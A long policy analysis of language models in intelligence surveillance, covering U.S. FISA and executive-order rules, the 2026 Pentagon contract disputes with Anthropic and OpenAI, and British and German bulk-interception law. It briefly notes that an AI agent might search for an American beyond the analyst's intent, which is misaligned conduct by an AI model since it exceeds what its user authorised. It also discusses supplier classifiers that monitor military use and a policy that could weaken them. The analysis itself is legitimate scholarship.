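An agency could also prevent the model from searching the web or the raw intercepts while it reads masked reports. That would protect the woman in Chicago fairly well, but it would protect a senator or a celebrity less well, because the model might recognise them from its training.

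Logs would help with both kinds of case if agencies recorded the model's answers as well as the analyst's questions. The agency that masked the names has a list of them, so software could compare that list with the model's answers and alert an auditor whenever a masked name appeared without an approved request. The auditor would learn of the leak soon after it happened, and the analyst would know this. The government has not disclosed whether any agency does this kind of check.

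### If Section 702 collection moved under the order

Senators Cotton and Grassley suggested an executive order to replace Section 702 if necessary. Such an order could not simply authorise the same surveillance. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* explains that FISA prevails where it overlaps with Executive Order 12333. FISA ordinarily requires an individual court order for collection from an American email company. It lets the attorney general approve some surveillance without the court, but only of channels used solely by foreign powers or of technical signals from property they control, and only when Americans' messages are unlikely to be picked up, so this exception would not cover the journalist in London.

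Once the last directives expired, the government could no longer compel companies to hand over accounts under Section 702. The Congressional Research Service notes that people can sue over improper disclosure, so a company that handed over accounts voluntarily might face lawsuits from its customers.

The NSA would therefore have to intercept more messages abroad, on cables or in foreign data centres. Encryption would keep it from reading some of them, and the interception would be less selective. An email provider can hand over one journalist's account, whereas equipment on a cable picks up the traffic of everyone using it, and agencies are allowed to collect in bulk when "technical or operational considerations" make it necessary. Tapping cables instead of requesting specific accounts could bring in more of Americans' messages while producing less intelligence about the original targets.

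The change would also cut off most of the public's information about the surveillance. The FISA Court would no longer review the rules each year. If the FBI searched the new data for Americans, those searches would not count toward the Section 702 total, which could fall from 7,413 to zero even if agents ran just as many searches. The 2024 act also would not require the Justice Department to audit each of those searches.

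Part of this has already happened for Americans abroad. Until June, an agency needed a court order to target one of them for foreign intelligence. The attorney general can now approve interception outside the United States without a court order, for up to 90 days at a time, after finding probable cause that the person is an agent, officer or employee of a foreign power.

### Bulk collection and the three tests

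Since 2016 the time limits and deletion rules have applied to an American's message from the moment the NSA receives it, even if a person never reads it. The rules on queries protect the message when software retrieves it for an analyst, but it is doubtful whether they apply when software uses it only to guide further analysis.

Executive Order 12333 does not limit how many Americans' messages an agency may gather. Executive Order 14086 restricts the purposes of bulk collection, and the annex requires the NSA to make every reasonable effort to reduce incidental collection, but neither sets a numerical limit. In the Bahamas, the practical limits were 30 days of storage and the time analysts had to listen, and language models weaken both.

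Outside review is weaker here than under Section 702. The NSA audits its own queries. The congressional intelligence committees can ask questions, but the CIA kept the full extent of one programme from the Senate's committee for years. The oversight board that uncovered it no longer has a quorum. People from qualifying countries can complain to a special review court that the Justice Department set up under Executive Order 14086, but Americans cannot use it.

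## The Pentagon's contracts with Anthropic and OpenAI

Intelligence agencies get their most capable language models from private companies, which can put conditions in their contracts. In early 2026 the AI developer Anthropic tried to stop the U.S. military from using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, rejected this condition. Much of the dispute concerned "domestic surveillance," a phrase that none of the published terms defines.

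### From the first contract to the ultimatum

U.S. defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's usage policy was looser for military customers than for the public. It allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and run offensive cyber operations, but "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or enforce the ban by technical means.

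That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a military AI platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

At a meeting with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it three days to accept the clause. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk, shutting it out of defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), and pointed out that one threat treated Claude as a danger and the other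 as essential.

On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that many critics thought the terms still allowed mass domestic surveillance, and that OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed to add stricter wording. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, conceded that the original wording had left "legitimate questions unanswered" about new ways AI might enable legal surveillance, according to TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people and civilians*.

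### What "domestic" describes

Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* describes its exception as "the mass domestic surveillance of Americans". The revised terms in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) bar the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the company's models for "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals".

Suppose a model summarises the journalist's emails, including the one about the wedding in Chicago. If "domestic" describes the target, the summary is foreign surveillance, because the target is a foreigner in London. If "domestic" describes the person whose words the model reads, the summary is domestic surveillance, and an agency could hardly use the model on foreign intercepts. If "domestic" describes the place of collection, everything the government collects under Section 702 is domestic, while a recording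 of the Chicago woman's call to a restaurant in Nassau is not.

Both companies probably meant their clauses on domestic surveillance to cover surveillance that targets Americans. Amodei supports using AI for "lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence missions", and OpenAI's terms allow for intelligence work with a foreign purpose. But on this reading, the clauses add little to the protection the law already gave Americans whose communications appear in foreign intercepts.

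The clauses also differ on whom they protect. "Americans" may or may not include a permanent resident such as Agron Hasbajrami. "U.S. persons and nationals" includes him and people from American Samoa who are U.S. nationals but not citizens. Neither phrase covers a foreign student in Boston. FISA protects that student from warrantless targeting, and OpenAI's contract separately promises to comply with FISA. Neither company's exception protects the journalist in London. *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?* (Irion, 2026) draws attention to people in that position.

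### "Unconstrained" and "intentionally"

OpenAI's original terms ruled out "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons’ private information". *Claude and the Constitution*, a list of questions for Congress that Just Security published in March 2026, asks what "unconstrained" means. Almost every surveillance programme has some constraint, and so would a model that scored every call in the Bahamas, because Executive Order 14086 limits the purposes for which agencies may use bulk data. The terms also refer to directives that require a "defined foreign intelligence purpose", and *Claude and the Constitution* asks whether collecting information on "antifa" would qualify.

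In March, OpenAI and the Pentagon added the word "intentionally" to their contract. FISA also bans intentionally targeting Americans, but that ban does not cover incidental collection. The contract might be stricter than FISA because it applies the word to how the Pentagon uses the model. An analyst who has a model rank 10 million messages, knowing that 200,000 involve Americans, intends to run the model on all of them.

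It is less clear whether the analyst also intends surveillance of Americans. In injury lawsuits, American courts usually treat a result as intended if the defendant knew it was substantially certain. Criminal law more often distinguishes knowing about a result from aiming at it. The contract's next sentence favours the narrower meaning, because it describes the ban as one on "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring". A government lawyer could reasonably argue that an analyst who comes across an American while searching for something else is not deliberately monitoring that person.

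AI agents weaken the word further. Anthropic had warned the Pentagon that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". For example, an agent might come across an American's phone number and search for it without the analyst intending it to. Senator Wyden's bill would still attribute that search to the analyst. OpenAI's clause has no such rule, so the Pentagon could argue that the search was not an intentional use.

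### What a promise to obey the law adds

A contractual promise to follow existing law gives the supplier a remedy. OpenAI notes that it could terminate the agreement if the Pentagon broke the terms; without the promise, it might have no grounds to do so. But OpenAI would first have to discover the violation, and the promise does not protect Americans from anything the law allows. For example, the NSA can legally have software label an American's email without a written reason, and a clause requiring lawful use would not change that.

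OpenAI argues that its promise goes further because the contract refers to surveillance laws "as they exist today". If so, the Pentagon could not use OpenAI's models more freely if the law changed. That protection would be valuable because a president can amend Executive Order 12333 without Congress. It might already have mattered in June, when the requirement for a court order to target Americans abroad lapsed.

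The published wording only weakly supports this claim. It gives the date of a directive on autonomous weapons, January 25, 2023, but cites FISA and the executive order only by title and refers to "applicable" Defense Department directives. A court could read the undated references as meaning the current versions. An unpublished part of the contract may be clearer.

For intercepts, a separate assurance matters more than this wording. OpenAI said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. That would keep the models away from most of the intercepted messages. But the assurance does not appear in the contract language OpenAI published. The NSA's deputy director wants access to "all" AI models, and the agency could negotiate a new agreement with different terms.

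### Buying data instead of intercepting it

Many phone apps record their users' locations, and companies called data brokers buy these records and can resell them to the government. Because the purchase involves no interception, FISA does not require a foreign target, and the FISA Court has no role. An agency could buy the movements of thousands of phones in Chicago without claiming that any of their owners had been in touch with a foreigner.

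The records may identify a phone only by a code, but its movements can reveal who owns it. Suppose the woman in Chicago lives in a building with 199 other people, and one person in a thousand in the area works for her employer. On average, 0.2 of her neighbours would work there too:

199 × 0.001 ≈ 0.2

A phone that is in her building at night and at that company during the workday is therefore probably hers. Software could then list the clinic, church and political meetings she visits, and find the phones that are often near hers. It could do the same for everyone else in the dataset.

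Amodei used purchased data as his main example of surveillance that is legal only because the law "has not yet caught up" with AI. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan gave a similar example in a court declaration that Just Security quotes. He said that people generally have no right to privacy on a public street, but that AI could combine millions of camera feeds to track a whole population. In both examples, the individual pieces of information are fairly harmless, and the intrusion comes from combining them.

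The Constitution may already limit the government's purchases of Americans' data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the FBI had violated the Fourth Amendment by obtaining months of a person's phone location records without a warrant. An agency could reply that brokers sell their records willingly, and *Carpenter* did not involve a sale. Restore the Fourth wants Congress to settle the question by requiring agencies to get a warrant before buying data about Americans if they would need one to collect the same data directly.

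The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in January 2021 that its staff had received permission five times in two and a half years to search location data from U.S. phones. The permission requirement seems to have kept the number of searches low. But that number does not show how many phones each search covered, and a model could profile everyone in the dataset in one approved search.

OpenAI's March revision addresses this route directly by covering surveillance through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The original terms protected only "private information", which might not include records that anyone can buy. An agency might still argue that coded location records are not identifiable, but the example of the Chicago woman's building shows why that argument is weak.

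### Three tasks under four sets of terms

The table assumes that the law permits each task and leaves aside the assurance about the NSA.

| Terms | Summarising a foreign target's emails with an American | Ranking a bulk dataset that includes Americans | Profiling Americans from purchased location data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's exception | Allowed | Unclear | Forbidden on a mass scale |
| OpenAI's original terms | Allowed | Allowed if the work has some constraint | Probably allowed |
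| OpenAI's revised terms | Allowed, unless the real aim is to monitor the American | Probably allowed | Forbidden if deliberate |
| "Any lawful use" | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Anthropic's exception does not define "surveillance", so it is unclear how it applies to the ranking task. If scoring messages counts as surveillance, then scoring 200,000 Americans' messages is plainly "mass" surveillance. If surveillance begins only when an analyst opens a message, the agency could score all of them and surveil only the few hundred it reads. The FISA Court faced much the same disagreement when it considered the NSA's definition of processing.

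Anthropic's wording is weaker than OpenAI's revision in one respect. Its restriction on "mass" surveillance would not cover a detailed profile of a single American, even though compiling one is deliberate monitoring. But "mass" could cover a large programme whose effect on Americans was foreseeable but not its purpose, which OpenAI's word "intentionally" might allow.

### Whether a supplier should set the limits

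The Pentagon's main argument was that an elected government should decide how the military uses its tools. In a post quoted by Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Todd Blanche wrote that control over military operations rests with the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive, and a supplier's policy might change whenever its ownership changes.

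Anthropic's limits also raised a practical worry. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic had suggested in December 2025 that officials call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. No commander would want to delay an operation for that call. An intelligence agency would have similar trouble if a supplier's lawyers read FISA more strictly than the FISA Court did.

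Officials added that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal and that the Pentagon had no interest in it. Michael argued that the department would therefore never do it, according to Zeale's *Trump orders agencies to stop using Anthropic technology*. But if that is right, a ban would have had little downside for the Pentagon beyond a possible dispute over its meaning. The argument is also no answer to Amodei's point about purchased data, which was that existing law allows too much.

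Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier. This is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic wanted a veto, since a company that declines some work does not control a customer who can go elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers. The answer would be less convincing if every leading developer insisted on the same limits.

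The Pentagon's conduct suggests that the wording was not the main obstacle. It agreed to OpenAI's ban on surveillance with purchased data within days of rejecting Anthropic's terms. On March 4, after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". The Pentagon may have objected more to a supplier that refused in public than to a written limit on surveillance.

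EFF's *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) sides with the company but objects to settling Americans' privacy protections in closed contract talks. The digital rights group wants Congress to write the safeguards. This is consistent with the Pentagon's main argument, because Congress is elected too.

### The presidential rules on AI

The executive branch had written its own safeguards in 2024, in a framework that accompanied President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25. The framework prohibited some uses of AI, required more scrutiny for high-impact uses and set minimum risk-management practices, according to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). It applied regardless of which company's model an agency used, unlike a supplier's policy.

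President Trump rescinded it on June 5, 2026, and replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The new memorandum forbids agencies to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" and makes their heads accountable for compliance. Like the "any lawful use" clause, it does not restrict lawful purchases of location data. It also refers to the privacy of "American citizens", and EPIC objects that noncitizens who are U.S. persons have rights too.

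Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the memorandum as part of a more careful approach to AI. That description fits the memorandum's testing and security requirements better than its few lines on surveillance. The memorandum also ordered a new governance policy and a classified annex within 90 days, so agencies may have more detailed rules than the memorandum contains.

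The memorandum's rules on suppliers could weaken OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI runs its models for the Pentagon on a cloud service with its own safety software, including classifiers that check for forbidden uses, and involves engineers with security clearances. OpenAI says this lets it verify independently that the Pentagon respects its limits. The memorandum tells agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that personnel depend on. A classifier that blocks an analyst's request prevents a use, so the Pentagon could insist on one that only reports problems.

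As far as the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. A supplier now has less room to bargain than Anthropic had in 2025. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use", according to Just Security.

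### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon relied on two procurement laws. On August 27 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. The court found no evidence that Anthropic could tamper with Claude once the Pentagon installed it. It also stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. EFF notes that the court did not decide whether a company's limits on the use of its technology are themselves protected speech.

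On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that balancing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility and that Hegseth had broken neither the law nor the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The same judges had written in April that the "impetus" for the designation was Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026) shows. If their ruling stands, a company that refuses such a clause risks being designated a supply-chain risk as well as losing the contract.

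Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote on November 20, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that a rehearing was likely, but the court does not appear to have decided by early December. The September ruling therefore still keeps Anthropic out of military contracts. But the government has not entirely stopped using its technology. The California court cited April news reports that the NSA had begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. The terms of that use are not public, so it is unknown whether the surveillance exception applies at the NSA, which holds most of the intercepts.

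Neither court had to decide what "domestic surveillance" means.

### The contracts and the three tests

A clause in an AI supplier's contract can restrict what software does with an American's message even if no person reads it, because the clause governs use of the model. None of the published clauses clearly restricts what a model does with intercepted messages. OpenAI's revised terms protect the Chicago woman more if the Pentagon buys her phone's location than if a model analyzes her email to the journalist.

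Only the word "mass" in these clauses refers to how many Americans surveillance may affect, and Anthropic did not specify a number. OpenAI's revision protects even one American, but only from deliberate monitoring.

OpenAI's engineers and classifiers could provide a check from outside the government, which Anthropic never had. They would have access to the requests and the model's answers, but not necessarily to the analyst's reasons for asking. A company that found a violation might have to choose between keeping quiet and ending a valuable contract. The woman in Chicago is not a party to the contract and would probably never learn of a violation.

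## Britain and Germany draw the line at different points

The woman in Chicago would keep her protection under American law if she moved to London, because she would still be a U.S. person. A British citizen who moved to Chicago would lose the main British safeguard, which depends on where people are, not their nationality. German law gives extra protection to Germans everywhere and to anyone in Germany. Germany's constitutional court has also held that foreigners abroad have a right to private communications, a right American courts have not recognized.

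### A rule about where people are

GCHQ intercepts communications in bulk under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*. The main purpose of a bulk interception warrant must be to obtain "overseas-related communications" or data about them. Overseas-related communications are those to or from someone outside the United Kingdom, the Channel Islands and the Isle of Man. A minister issues the warrant, and a judicial commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, must approve it.

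Since this only has to be the main purpose, GCHQ may incidentally pick up domestic messages. A message from Leeds to Bristol might pass through a server in New York and travel on the same cable as the wedding email from Chicago.

A stricter rule applies when staff choose what to read. Under section 152 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, they need a separate warrant, called a targeted examination warrant, to select content using criteria "referable to an individual known to be in the British Islands" if the purpose is to find messages to or from that person.

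British law reverses the positions of the two people in the wedding correspondence. A GCHQ analyst may search for the Chicago woman's address without the separate warrant, but needs that warrant to search for the journalist's. On the wording of section 152 alone, a search for her address could also return everything she had exchanged with him, because the search criterion refers to her. Section 152 has no equivalent of the American ban on reverse targeting, though every selection must be necessary and proportionate and serve a purpose listed in the warrant.

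If a target flies to London or turns out to have been there all along, a senior officer can authorise staff to keep selecting that person's messages until the end of the fifth working day. The agency must notify the minister.

### Whether a question refers to anyone

Section 152 covers descriptions as well as names and addresses, because it applies even when nobody knows who the individual is. For example, once GCHQ knew that a particular nurse was in Leeds, an analyst could not ask a model for everything written by "the nurse who brought the banners".

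The ban applies only to a question that refers to a particular individual whom GCHQ knows to be in Britain. "Who is organising the protest?" doesn't, because the organisers are unknown. If a model ranked the nurse's messages first, an analyst could read them without the separate warrant. Her lawyer could argue that a question about a protest in Leeds obviously concerns people in Leeds, but the question still wouldn't refer to a particular individual.

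The general conditions would still apply if a model ranked new messages overnight and showed an analyst the top twenty. The model would have selected those messages for examination, even if nobody typed a search term, so the selection would have to be necessary, proportionate and tied to the warrant's purposes. The NSA's rules are less clear about the same ranking because their definition of a query depends on a search term.

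Suppose several of the top messages come from one phone in Leeds, and the model therefore moves that phone's other messages up the list. It is now using a criterion that refers to one person in order to find her messages, so GCHQ would need the separate warrant if it knew she was in Britain. An inspector might never find out, because an agency can log the terms an analyst types, but a criterion that a model starts using partway through a ranking may exist only in its calculations.

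The word "known" also helps the agency when it does not know where someone is. Staff may go ahead with a selection if the head of the agency considers that it would not break the ban. A model that could infer an author's location from a message would make it harder for the agency to claim ignorance, as a better filter would have done for the NSA in 2011.

### Less protection for metadata

GCHQ staff need the separate warrant only for the content of messages. They may select metadata, which the Act calls "secondary data", by criteria that refer to someone in Britain, as long as they meet the general conditions. GCHQ can therefore look up whom the journalist in London emails, and when, without the warrant it would need to search what he writes.

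The government has argued that analysts need metadata to work out whether someone is in Britain. That is a good reason to check a phone's location but a weaker one for mapping its owner's friendships, and section 152 doesn't distinguish between the two uses.

Secondary data can include details software extracts from the body of a message, if they don't reveal its meaning. A phone number in an email signature would qualify, but the label "planning a protest" would not. A vector probably shouldn't either, since its purpose is to represent meaning. But software might infer the protest from metadata alone if forty people who had never been in contact began calling the same nurse in the same week.

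### Four stages of bulk interception

The leading European ruling on these systems is the European Court of Human Rights' *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), which concerned the British law that the 2016 Act replaced. The court applies the European Convention on Human Rights, whose Article 8 protects private life and correspondence.

The court divided bulk interception into four stages. The last column of the table shows where language models could do some of the work.

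| Stage | Older method | With a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Interception and initial storage | Equipment copies traffic and discards some of it | Software also turns each message into a vector |
| Applying selectors | Software looks for addresses or keywords | A model scores every message against a question |
| Examination | An analyst reads the selected messages | A model summarises them for the analyst |
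| Keeping, using and sharing the results | An analyst writes a report | A model drafts the report or acts on the results |

Article 8 applies at every stage, but the court held that the intrusion grows with each stage. Copying a message and discarding it immediately is a slight intrusion. The need for safeguards is greatest near the end, when an analyst examines what a particular person wrote. The Information Law and Policy Centre's *Not So Grand* (2021) notes that the court had earlier treated access to the data as a separate intrusion but abandoned this approach in its 2021 judgment.

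Ranking messages by meaning belongs to the second stage, because it determines which ones an analyst will examine. But when a model is used to classify the Chicago woman's remark about murdering the caterer as joking or serious, it does work that the court placed in the third stage.

Because Article 8 already applies, a British court could assess such a model by deciding only how strong the safeguards should be, without ruling on whether a machine can invade privacy. Under the NSA's definition of processing, by contrast, the same software is either exempt from the rules on queries or fully subject to them.

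### The safeguards and the violations

The court required "end-to-end safeguards". An independent body must authorise bulk interception at the outset, the agency must assess at each stage whether its measures are necessary and proportionate, and the operation must have independent supervision and a review afterwards.

Britain's old system lacked several safeguards. A minister authorised interception without independent approval, and warrant applications did not list the categories of selectors that analysts would use. Analysts could also use selectors linked to identifiable people without prior internal approval. The court's press release, *UK surveillance regime* (2021), records a unanimous finding that the system violated Article 8. The court also found that the system violated freedom of expression, because the law did not adequately protect journalists' confidential material.

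The 2016 Act corrected the most basic fault by requiring a judicial commissioner's approval. The requirement to list categories of selectors is harder to apply to language models. A judge can use a category such as "email addresses of suspected arms dealers" to work out roughly whose messages analysts will read, but "questions in plain English" gives almost no indication. An agency could inform the judge better by listing the subjects analysts may ask about and the instructions given to any model that continuously ranks messages.

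The court ruled 12 to 5 that there was no violation in how Britain requested intercepts from foreign governments and agencies. The finding matters because an American agency can target the journalist in London more easily than GCHQ can search for his messages. Britain therefore needs rules that prevent GCHQ from getting material through a partner that it would need a warrant to select itself.

### Complaints from people abroad

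Joshua Wieder lived in Florida and Claudio Guarnieri in Berlin when they complained that British agencies might have intercepted their messages. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints against the agencies, refused to investigate because neither man lived in Britain.

In *Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights held that the European Convention on Human Rights covered the two applicants. Privacy International's *Judgment says that UK cannot digitally spy on people outside its borders* quotes the court's central reasoning that interference with privacy takes place where an agency intercepts, searches, examines and uses the messages. The alleged surveillance took place in Britain, so Britain was responsible for it.

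Under the ruling, the woman in Chicago could complain to the British tribunal about unlawful surveillance by GCHQ. She would still not have the protection that section 152 gives someone in Leeds, because she is outside the British Islands.

Tzanou (2023), on the Strasbourg Observers blog, calls the judgment "laconic" and says the court missed a chance to send a clear message about surveillance across borders. AI makes one of the unanswered questions more pressing. An agency could copy messages from a cable in one country, rank them on servers in another and show the results to an analyst in London. The court's reasoning covers the reading in London, but it is less clear whether it covers the millions of messages that the model ranked abroad and nobody read.

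### What British inspectors can find

The Investigatory Powers Commissioner inspects how the agencies use their powers. In 2019 the commissioner found that MI5, the domestic security service, had stored material obtained under warrants in a computer system that lacked proper controls on copying and deletion. MI5 had known about the problem for some time before it told the commissioner. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled in 2023 that MI5 had held some of the data unlawfully for years.

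As with the FISA Court, an outside body learned of a serious fault late because it depended on the agency to report it. The fault would matter more with language models. If an agency doesn't know where its copies of a message are, it can't be sure that it has deleted the vector, the summary and any training data made from that message.

In Britain, the Act requires the commissioner to have a technology panel, which advises on how new technology affects surveillance and on techniques for making surveillance less intrusive. A panel like this could test a ranking model on invented messages from people in Leeds and measure how often it treated the senders as being abroad.

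### Germany's right for foreigners abroad

Reporters Without Borders and seven individuals, some of them journalists, challenged a 2016 law that let the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, intercept messages between foreigners abroad. When parliament passed the law, it assumed that the constitutional right to private communications did not apply to foreigners abroad.

In its *Judgment of the First Senate of 19 May 2020*, the Federal Constitutional Court held that fundamental rights restrict German authorities wherever they act, and that the right to private communications protects foreigners abroad as well as people in Germany. The court found the law unconstitutional and gave Parliament until the end of 2021 to replace it.

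The court allowed bulk interception. It accepted that the BND must look for threats it cannot yet identify, in countries where German authorities have few other sources of information. But it called this an exceptional power, which Parliament could give only to a foreign intelligence agency that generally cannot itself act on the information.

Germans have stronger protection than foreigners. The BND may not use strategic surveillance, the German term for this kind of interception, to target a German citizen, even one abroad. It needs an individual warrant based on specific grounds. The court's main reason was that German authorities can act against a German much more easily than against a foreigner who may never come to Germany.

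The journalist in London would be better off under this ruling than under Section 702. The Federal Constitutional Court said that the chance of getting useful information does not by itself justify targeting journalists, and that a court-like body should generally review such surveillance in advance. It allowed special rules for surveillance that serves only to inform the government.

### When automated deletion is harmless

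The German court also dealt with machine processing that no person sees. Suppose the BND's equipment copies one email from Munich to Hamburg and another from Lagos to Marseille. Software identifies the Munich email as domestic and deletes it without leaving a trace. It checks the Lagos email for search terms, finds none and deletes that too.

On the court's reasoning, the BND has interfered with the privacy of the official in Lagos because it wanted to know whether the Lagos email contained intelligence. It has not interfered with the privacy of the person in Munich, since it had no interest in the contents of the Munich email and copied it only because its equipment could not avoid doing so. Under the observability theory, neither person has lost any privacy.

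The court's distinction would help an agency that used a language model to delete domestic messages. The model could analyse the Munich email closely, and there would be no interference if the email were then completely deleted. If the BND kept the email's vector or used the email to improve its model, it would be keeping information from the message and would lose that defence.

### How well the filters work

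Germany's main internet hubs carry foreign and domestic traffic together. Between 2004 and 2008, the BND and the NSA tapped cables at a Deutsche Telekom switching centre in Frankfurt in an operation called Eikonal. The BND ended the operation after realising it could not fully separate the two kinds of traffic.

The filter described in the 2020 judgment, called DAFIS, checks for signs of a German connection, such as an address ending in ".de". It also compares each message with a list of phone numbers, email addresses and other identifiers that the BND attributes to Germans or people in Germany. The government told the court that the system could match an IP address, the number that identifies a device or network online, to a country with 98% certainty. The other checks are meant to catch people in Germany whose traffic appears to come from abroad. The parties disagreed about the filter's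 reliability, and according to the judgment, the number of messages it wrongly classes as foreign is unknown.

A small error rate matters a great deal in bulk. If N is the number of messages a system copies each day, g the share that involve Germans or people in Germany, and e the share of those that the filter misses, then:

missed messages = N × g × e

Suppose the system copies 100 million messages a day and 20% of them have a German connection. An error rate of 2% gives:

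100,000,000 × 0.20 × 0.02 = 400,000 a day

That is 146 million a year. The 2% is only an illustration, because the government's figure covers IP addresses and the other checks should correct some mistakes. But even a filter that missed one message in a thousand would let through 20,000 a day, or 7.3 million a year.

Under the system the court reviewed, few of these messages would have reached a reader. The BND deleted any content that matched none of its search terms, and forwarded an average of 260 intercepts a day to its departments. In the example, about 80.4 million messages remain after filtering, and 0.5% of them, or about 400,000, have a German connection. If the search terms matched those messages as often as the rest, only about one of the 260 would involve a German or someone in Germany. A language model that scored every remaining message against a question would process all 400,000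 messages with a German connection.

The court ordered Parliament to make the BND use automatic filters as far as technically possible and keep improving them as technology advances. If staff later find that a message has a protected connection, they must delete it immediately unless it points to an immediate danger to life or another vital interest. (Parliament may allow separate, stricter surveillance of messages between Germany and other countries.)

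The duty to improve gives the BND a reason to adopt better filters, which the NSA lacked in 2011. A language model might notice that two people with American email accounts are arranging to pick up their children from a school in Munich. If such a model proved reliable, the BND might have to use it.

The BND would lose some intelligence this way. In the example, a filter that wrongly deleted 2% of the 80 million foreign messages would lose 1.6 million a day. Holding uncertain messages in a separate store would reduce the loss, but the BND would then keep messages it has good reason to think are German.

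### A limit on volume

The German court also told Parliament to restrict how much data the BND takes from each transmission channel, which American law does not require. This is the limit that matters most for automation. The court warned that actual capacity was not a sufficient limit because processing technology changes so quickly.

Parliament capped the volume at 30%, and the July 2026 draft of the reform lowered the cap to 15%. In *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf des Gesetzes zur Reform der Nachrichtendienste*, an opinion requested by a German civil liberties group, Schantz (2026) argues that even the lower cap has no practical effect because it applies to the networks' capacity rather than the traffic they carry.

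Suppose a network can carry 100 terabits a second but normally carries 25. A cap of 15% of capacity would allow the BND to take 15 terabits:

(0.15 × 100) / 25 = 0.60

The BND could therefore copy 60% of the traffic, and under a 30% cap of the same kind it could copy everything. A cap based on actual traffic would be a real limit, but it would not determine how many people's messages a model could read.

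### The 2024 ruling on cyber threats

The BND may also search communications between Germany and other countries, such as an email from a hospital in Munich to a software supplier in Chicago. In its *Order of 8 October 2024*, the Federal Constitutional Court considered a power to search these communications for cyber threats. It called the power's reach "exceptional" and much more serious than that of the powers it had reviewed in 1999, when people communicated far less electronically.

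The court accepted the aim, since attacks from abroad can shut down hospitals and power stations. But it found the power partly unconstitutional. Among other faults, the law did not clearly require the BND to remove purely domestic messages, and independent oversight was too weak. Parliament had until the end of 2026 to correct the faults, according to *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts* (Mihr, Jung and Härting, 2026), a submission for Reporters Without Borders.

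Looking for malicious code is a fairly good use of automated analysis, because software can search for a known pattern without interpreting what anyone has written. A model that looks for people who might be planning an attack must interpret their messages and will make more mistakes. The threat is the same in both cases, so a rule that specifies only the purpose would allow both.

### The reform of 2026

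The German parliament passed a reform of the intelligence laws on November 13, 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline (Hausding, *Bundestag reformiert das Nachrichtendienstrecht*, 2026). The reform goes far beyond fixing the faults the court had found. According to Großwald's *Berlin's Cabinet Adopts the Intelligence Reform Giving BND and BfV Active Measures*, the government's bill contained new laws for the BND and the domestic intelligence agency, the BfV, as well as the first separate law for the Independent Control Council, which oversees the BND. beck-aktuell's *Nachrichtendienstreform beschlossen* (2026) lists secretly entering homes, blocking data streams and disabling servers among the agencies' new powers.

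Nina Warken, the minister responsible for the BND, defended the bill in September, saying that Germany had relied too often on its partners for its security and that the reform would strengthen oversight by giving it to the council. In July, the federal data protection commissioner and several civil society groups had concluded that the plans were disproportionate and violated fundamental rights, according to Leisegang (2026) in *„Ein erheblicher Überwachungsdruck für die Gesellschaft“*.

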